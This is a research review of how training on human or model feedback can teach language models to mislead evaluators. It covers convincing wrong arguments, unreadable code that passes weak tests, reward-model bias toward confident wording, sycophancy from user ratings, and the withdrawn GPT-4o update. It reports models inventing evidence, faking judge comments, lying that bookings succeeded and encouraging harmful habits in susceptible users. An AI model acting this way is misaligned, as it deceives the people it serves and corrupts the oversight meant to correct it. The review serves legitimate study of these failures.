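The matrix **B** requires beliefs about every possible sequence of states in a computer, which nobody forms. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes episodes by *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its value to the evaluator. The evaluator's score is the same sum, but with the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The ambiguity disappears if the feature strengths of every possible episode can be written as weighted sums of the believed strengths across all observations.

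In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses the security hole in one of them. The four scores then give no information about the value of security holes, so a return function that rewards security holes fits the scores perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices resolves this ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the earlier hole. The evaluator can miss some faults, but it must notice each kind of fault at least some of the time. The developers must also know which faults the evaluator noticed.

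Lang and Forré suggest letting a large language model supply this knowledge, so that nobody has to write down the beliefs. Developers would first give the model only what the evaluator saw, and fit a linear function from the model's internal activity to the evaluator's scores. They would then give the model the full episode and use the same function to compute the reward. In the worked example, the function would have to learn that failed installations are bad using only silent logs and other observations, and then apply this when the model's input includes the hidden failure.

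This is most plausible when the evaluator lacks information. If the evaluator has the information but doesn't understand it, the model would have to misunderstand it in the same way. Lang and Forré propose instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They have not tested these methods, and they point to a problem with imitation. Earlier work found that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. A model could therefore imitate the evaluator's mistakes in its answers while its internal activity still represented the security hole, and the fitted function would then attribute the evaluator's good score to the hole.

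## Human judges of trained arguments and programs

Evaluators who can see everything relevant may still misjudge it, especially when they have little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, but hardly more of the outputs were correct. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A critique on the conference's 2026 blog track argued that on one of the study's two tasks, neither the policy nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer.

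### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues compare three rewards. The true reward is correctness. The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time. The *training reward* is an automatic substitute for the human reward, since asking people about every output during training would cost too much. The policy learns only from the training reward, so it will mislead people only if what raises that reward also persuades them.

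The first task is reading comprehension, using the QuALITY dataset. Each question is about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and has two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy picks an answer and argues for it. The second task, from the APPS benchmark, is to write a Python program for a difficult problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there are 34 on average.

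Both policies were small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples of the task and then trained them with PPO. They used three training rewards in separate runs:

- For question answering, a *task-specific* reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages.
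- Also for question answering, a *general* reward model, which had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies to their own prompts.
- For programming, a simple rule that rewards a program if it passes the problem's two easiest tests.

The programming rule imitates human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people and 0.49 between people and the full set of tests.

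For the final evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork to judge the answers. These judges had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already removed candidates who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. The same evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

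### More approval, mostly for wrong outputs

The table compares each model before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

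Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. If we treat it as constant, we can estimate from the first two rows how the extra approvals split between correct and wrong outputs, because approving one more wrong output raises the error rate and approving one more correct output lowers it. With the general reward, wrong outputs account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval, and in programming they account for practically all of the 14.3-point rise. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong outputs rose by about 10.8 points while approvals of correct ones fell by about 4.8.

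The question-answering evaluators were not very reliable to begin with. They had three minutes for a passage that most people would need about 15 minutes to read. About half of the answers were correct, so Youden's *J* is one minus twice the error rate. *J* fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward, and from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. Because *J* was negative with the task-specific reward, further training on those verdicts would have pushed the policy towards wrong answers.

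### Why the errors count as induced

The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the false-positive rate could rise even if the model argued exactly as before. If training had taught it to answer the easy questions, its remaining mistakes would be on hard questions, where people also make more mistakes.

For question answering, the restriction comes close to the intervention test. Each question has only one wrong option, so both models gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. The programming comparison is less controlled, because two wrong programs can contain different bugs, and one bug may be easier to find than the other.

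Less careful judging doesn't explain the result either. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On question answering, they used the full three minutes for both models. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The samples are modest, however, with about 100 questions for each false-positive rate and ten students for the programming result.

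Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On question answering, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". These results are good evidence that the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong outputs more convincing.

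However, training on correctness can also make people's judgements worse. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution then judged the model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than before. During training, the solutions grew long, often worked through the problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. By the intervention test, the policy induced these errors, because its way of writing caused them. But training never rewarded the policy for an evaluator's mistake, so the errors were a side effect.

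### How wrong outputs got past the evaluators

On question answering, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing. When asked what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals, the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and supported this with made-up figures about the gains to the British and American economies. The evaluator agreed because of these figures. In other cases, the model quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

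The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model wrote less readable code, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. It also avoided the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let evaluators see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The evaluators couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests of their own, and the program passed all three.

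Weak tests may therefore explain much of the programming result. The policy earned its reward by passing two easy tests, and the evaluators also relied on easy tests, so a program that passed the first set would often pass the second. Persuasion in the ordinary sense may have played little part. The less readable code probably added to the effect, because it made evaluators depend entirely on their tests.

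Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier work had used a probe to catch a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and the probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the RLHF-trained model, the same kind of probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the deliberately flawed model switches to bad code when it sees a trigger, which leaves a trace in its internal activity. A model that has only learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong.

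### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the question-answering experiment with the original code, intending to build on it. At first they got the same result with the general reward model, as the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models almost always gave the same answer, choosing "A" about 98% of the time in some runs and "B" about as often in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose "B" 88.5% of the time.

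They traced this to the code that prepared the passages, which cut each one to a limit of roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can't read more than 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but this limit was far lower. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the policy could only guess on most questions.

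The reward model received even less information. Its inputs were the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. It could score an argument by how closely it resembled the good ones in its training data, but not by whether a quotation was real. A table in the paper's appendix lists these inputs without the story, so Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the paper nowhere mentions these limits. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission, and describes the procedure as a standard form of RLHF.

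The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, and they did not retrain that model.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This time, accuracy rose with the training reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

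They had also replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and made the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards. In new instructions, they told the reward model to distrust any quotation that an automatic check had not found in the story. This made invented quotations, one of the original model's most effective tactics, much less useful.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the policy needed the story to learn the task. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. The missing text therefore can't have been the only cause of that fall, although the researchers say elsewhere that it was. The older model or the original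 prompts must have contributed, but the researchers did not test these separately.

They count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises and accuracy falls. A run where the reward rises and accuracy stays flat would not count, even though it would fit the main finding of Wen and colleagues that approval rose without any real gain in correctness.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study after the corrected run, so we don't know how people would judge the corrected model's answers. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The researchers also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, but they see no reason why it would avoid the problem, since it was never given the stories.

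### The reply

The original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design, meant to imitate a realistic situation in which people don't have time to check a long article. They pointed to earlier experiments where the judges couldn't read the full story, and added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

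They stood by the word "unintended", saying that they had not prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. The training reward was flawed, but the people the model misled were not part of it. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

The reply on intent is reasonable, since a flawed reward is not the same as an instruction to deceive, but the reply on realism is weaker. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A person with three minutes can also look up at least one doubtful claim, whereas the reward model could not look up any. Most importantly, an evaluator's lack of time does not justify withholding the story from the policy. A company that trains an assistant to answer questions about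 documents would normally let it read them.

### What missing information does to training

Both sides accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead the people who provide it. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and add that it has happened in deployed products, though those products learned from their users' approval. The two sides disagree about how often and to what extent ordinary RLHF with hired annotators leads a model to act on this incentive.

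If a policy lacks the information to tell which of two answers is right, it will be right about half the time whatever it does. The part of the gradient that points towards correct answers is then close to zero, so training can raise the reward only by changing how the policy presents its answers.

An evaluator that lacks the information to check an answer causes a different problem. Suppose a reward model without access to the story gives a plain argument 0.5 and an argument with a quotation 0.8, whether or not the answer is right. A policy then gains 0.3 by adding a quotation, real or invented, but gains nothing by answering correctly, even if it can. If the reward model can check the story, it might give 0.9 for a right answer with a real quotation and 0.2 for a wrong answer with an invented one. A policy with access to the story then gets the most reward by answering correctly.

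Chandna and colleagues tested the case where both the policy and the evaluator have the story and the case where neither does. They did not test a policy that has read everything with an evaluator that hasn't, which is probably the most common case in practice and the one that best fits the original argument about busy evaluators. Such a policy could learn to answer correctly if true answers are easier to argue for, but otherwise the reward does not favor correct answers.

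A policy can learn to persuade a judge even when the judge has all the relevant information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Both models could see the whole question, but the judge was not good enough at maths to use that information reliably. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. The experiment involved no human judges, and people would probably notice some of these tricks.

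### Other studies with human judges

No published study appears to have repeated the evaluation by Wen and colleagues with new people and a corrected training procedure. A few other studies are relevant to parts of the question.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong maths solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Over successive rounds of training, people given 45 seconds per solution also found the errors harder to spot. This suggests that what fools a model can also fool a person, as Wen and colleagues' explanation requires. But Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model for being wrong, and they describe this part of their human study as a pilot with possible design flaws.

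Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they questioned an AI adviser. The adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. People were right 51.25% of the time before and 48.75% after, so hearing one side from a capable model did not help them on average. Nobody trained the adviser on people's answers, so the experiment can't show whether such training would have made their judgements worse.

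Preference training does not always make a model much more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how far texts from several versions of a Llama model shifted the political attitudes of 835 participants. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, where the preferred one had changed more minds, added only 0.03. The political questions had no correct answers, and the model learned from a fixed set of pairs. In the PPO runs of Wen and colleagues, the policy kept writing new arguments and receiving scores for them, so it had more opportunity to find arguments that the reward model would score highly.

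## Confident tone and polished style in preference ratings

Training changed more than the tone of Wen and colleagues' models. Other studies change only the tone, for example from "I am not sure that the answer is A" to "I am sure that the answer is A". These studies bear on two claims that are easy to confuse: that evaluators respond to tone, and that training makes a policy sound more confident than its accuracy warrants. A rating experiment is enough to show the first, but showing the second requires comparing the policy before and after training. There is much more evidence for the first claim.

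### Human ratings

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers then checked some of the texts themselves.

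| Instructed tone | Texts with errors, according to crowd workers | Texts with errors, according to researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The instructions changed the facts in the texts as well as their tone, so this is not quite the intervention test. The assertive texts contained more errors, while the cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own checks account for this, but they covered only about 60 texts per style, so the 12.5% represents fewer than ten errors.

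Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68). People may reward an assertive tone, or good texts may sound more assertive.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answer exam or trivia questions and explain the same answer to each question in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the level of confidence. The study asked 179 people to estimate the probability that the answers were right, and each person saw a question in only one version.

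People's estimates rose with each step in stated confidence for all three models. The Bayes factors were above 100, so the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording mattered than if it did not. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%.

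The shortest version is the only one that changes just the tone. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about two carts that had collided and stuck together, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions. A reader who trusts that explanation less is reacting partly to the bad physics. The participants also knew little about the exam questions, and an expert would probably rely less on tone.

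### Reward models

Reward models show the same preference for confident wording, often more strongly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left the others plain. A sound reward model, they argue, should score the four combinations in this order:

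*r*(right) ≥ *r*(right, hedged) ≥ *r*(wrong, hedged) ≥ *r*(wrong).

By this standard, a penalty for hedging is an error only when it pushes a right answer below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues found that this happened often. When they hedged the right answer, reward models scored it above an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, scored a hedged right answer to a school maths question above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

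They also had a language model expand correct maths solutions from about 170 words to about 480. The two middle columns of the table show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one of about 180 words.

| Reward model | Correct solution, short | Correct solution, long | Points lost by hedging, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
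| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for longer solutions rather than a better ability to identify correct ones. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

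The penalty for hedging was easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a reward model's activations on hedged and plain answers to get a direction, then subtracted the component along that direction from each answer's activations before the model computed its score. The average penalty fell to less than two points in every model, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The method did not work for the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

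Removing one bias may not be enough if the policy can exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment in which a policy trained to exploit only one of two biases, towards length or towards agreement with the user, also came to exploit the other.

### Style adjustment in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, which took the name Arena in early 2026, ranks models by its users' votes. In 2024 the research group that ran it tried to separate style from substance in those votes. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and fits these strengths to the votes by logistic regression. The adjusted version adds style terms:

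P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The four *z* terms compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is a relative difference, (*f*_A − *f*_B)/(*f*_A + *f*_B), rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more against an answer of 20 tokens than against one of 500.

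Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time. This small advantage can still change a model's rank by many places when many models have similar strengths. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

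Arena later added emoji count and tone to the style factors it controls for, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for tone, emojis and formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7. By October 2026 the style-adjusted ranking was the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page.

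The regression can't establish that the adjusted ranking shows quality without style, although people often read it that way. Because every model has its own β, the length coefficient comes from how a model's results vary with the relative length of its answers. A model may write longer answers to questions where it has more useful content to include. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. If users vote for the explanation, the regression still attributes the votes to length and lowers the model's score for something useful.

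Tone raises the same problem. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to some users having asked the model to make fun of them. For those users, a harsh reply was the right answer. The adjustment can also remove too little, because the effect of any unlisted stylistic feature remains in β. Separating these cases would require randomly varying an answer's style while keeping its content fixed, as Steyvers and colleagues did with stated confidence. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomized trials.

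The same regression can also correct for exogenous errors. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a term in May 2026 for users' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of comparison. An answer's side of the screen, unlike its length and tone, is outside the model's control.

### Rewording a trained policy's answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When they reworded the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Gupta and Joshi cite this figure to show how much a policy can gain from wording.

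They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, using only the scores of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then took the policy's solutions to the following year's problems and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The average scores on those problems were:

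- 0.246 for the untrained policy
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy after rephrasing

Training had added 0.395 and rephrasing removed 0.169 of it, which is 43%.

The remaining 57%, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, is not evidence of better reasoning. So few answers were correct that most of it must also come from something other than correctness, such as elaborate but flawed working that remains when the answer is reworded.

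Before training, Tiwari and colleagues tested for sensitivity to style by rephrasing ordinary solutions, and the average score from a larger Skywork model fell by only 0.02. They did not report the same test for the smaller model they trained against, so the difference between the models may explain some of the contrast with the training results. But both results could hold for a single model, because rephrasing ordinary solutions may never produce the few high-scoring wordings that training finds.

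Tiwari and colleagues used the smaller Skywork model's gradients to search for 100 tokens that raised its scores for flawed solutions. Appending the tokens to eight flawed solutions not used in the search raised their average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

A second reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, resisted this attack but failed faster in training. It looks for the first wrong step, and the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero.

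### When a preference for confidence makes a policy overconfident

An evaluator can reward confidence without making the policy overconfident. Suppose the policy has a probability *p* of being right. Compared with hedging, let confident wording add *G* to its reward if the answer is right and subtract *L* if it is wrong. Confidence then pays when *p* · *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

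With *G* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.3, the policy gains by sounding confident only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, so its tone helps readers judge whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues showed that readers can use this information. When the researchers kept only readers' estimates for answers whose stated confidence matched the model's internal probabilities, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' default explanations.

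If the evaluator also scores wrong answers higher when they sound confident, *L* is negative and sounding confident raises the policy's expected score at every value of *p*. In the earlier invented example, confident wording raised acceptance by 5 points for right answers and by 30 for wrong ones. The policy's gain from sounding confident is then 0.05*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*), which grows as the policy becomes less likely to be right. The gain is about 6 points on a question the policy gets right 95% of the time, and 25 points on one it gets right 20% of the time.

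The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested mostly fit this second case. In 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the model scored an unhedged wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge more than half the time. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy, though, so their results show an incentive to leave hedges out of wrong answers but not whether a trained policy would learn to do so.

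Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without RLHF. But the two models also differ in size, developer and data. RLHF also doesn't always remove caution. Llama 2's default answer to a question about how to make sloe gin included a warning that making it might be illegal.

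The default explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues conveyed too much confidence. On exam questions, people overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time, but people reading the explanations did so only about 60% of the time. However, the study did not compare these models with the same models before preference training. The researchers had also chosen many questions that the models found hard, so people may have expected the models to be as accurate as usual.

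Kenton and colleagues followed a policy through training, and it adopted authoritative language as its accuracy fell, but its judge was another language model. The closest case with human voters is the experimental version of Llama 4 that dropped in Arena's tone-adjusted ranking. Arena's operators said in April 2025 that Meta had customized this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The drop suggests that voters preferred it partly for its tone and emojis, although the adjustment measured cheerfulness, not certainty.

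## Training on users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' reactions as well as on paid ratings. Reactions such as a thumbs-up or a heart are free to developers, and a popular product collects huge numbers of them. The evaluator is then the person the policy is serving, whose approval it can win with flattery or persuasion as well as with a good answer. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

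### Users compared with hired annotators

An annotator usually works from written guidelines, sometimes with a correct answer for reference, and has no personal interest in the verdict. A user often asks because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to check the reply against. They may also want a particular answer. For example, someone who shows a chatbot their business plan probably hopes to hear that it is good. Users also come back, so their ratings can depend on beliefs that earlier replies helped to form.

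A policy can also tell users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. But a user's messages and any stored memory of earlier chats give the policy information about that user. Annotators who rate replies to their own chats reveal the same kind of information.

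In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a test on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, as only about one in a thousand replies does. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, each with a different weight on this reward model. The weights on two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, were the same in all three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

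| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot trained with the highest weight on this reward sometimes said goodbye in every reply while the user was still writing. This was an error in the reward model, not necessarily in the users' feedback. The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed more with false beliefs, so the test is evidence that approval and helpfulness can diverge, but not that the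 chatbot became more sycophantic.

### Targeting susceptible users

Williams and colleagues studied more harmful behaviour, using language models to simulate the users and their ratings. They set up four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** the user describes a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking, and gives high ratings to replies that encourage it.
- **Booking:** the policy tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure.
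- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Users who try it have a good experience in the simulation, which raises their later ratings.
- **Politics:** the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user rewards agreement.

Each round of training made the replies in the best-rated conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already undergone safety training and at first rarely behaved harmfully. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

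In these runs, every user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart by their profiles, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The result held even when the profiles did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

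An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while the figures for everyone else are 10% and 80%. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sound advice earns 79.0% approval and encouraging everyone earns 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns the most, 80.2%. A policy that couldn't tell users apart would do best by giving everyone sound advice.

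An average over all users hides this kind of targeting. Suppose users approve of a harmful reply in 1% of conversations before training, and training raises this to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 2.8%. A developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user at all. Average approval also rises by about a point, which looks like progress. To find the problem, the developer would have to know which groups of users to compare and then compare their error rates.

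Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on them, scores often barely changed, even if every user had rewarded harmful replies. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

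### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. The models scored better on the benchmarks, which overstated how much safer they had become.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter rarely flagged this as harmful, so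 the user and filter together still made repeatable errors that the policy learned to exploit.

Reading the policy's reasoning might not have helped a developer much. When Williams and colleagues asked a model trained in the therapy setting to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, although they had not trained it on such reasoning.

Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. But all the users were simulated, and 2% is the smallest share the main experiment tested, not an estimate of how many real people would reward such replies. Real users are probably harder to tell apart than users with written profiles, and their ratings are less consistent.

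### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

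OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

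Adding a new reward can lead a policy to flatter users even if the existing reward stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If the total reward is the primary reward plus *w* times the thumbs-up reward, the flattering reply gets the higher total when *w* exceeds 0.4.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model will do better on such a test,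 so the test isn't an independent check.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback and to give them more control over the model's personality.

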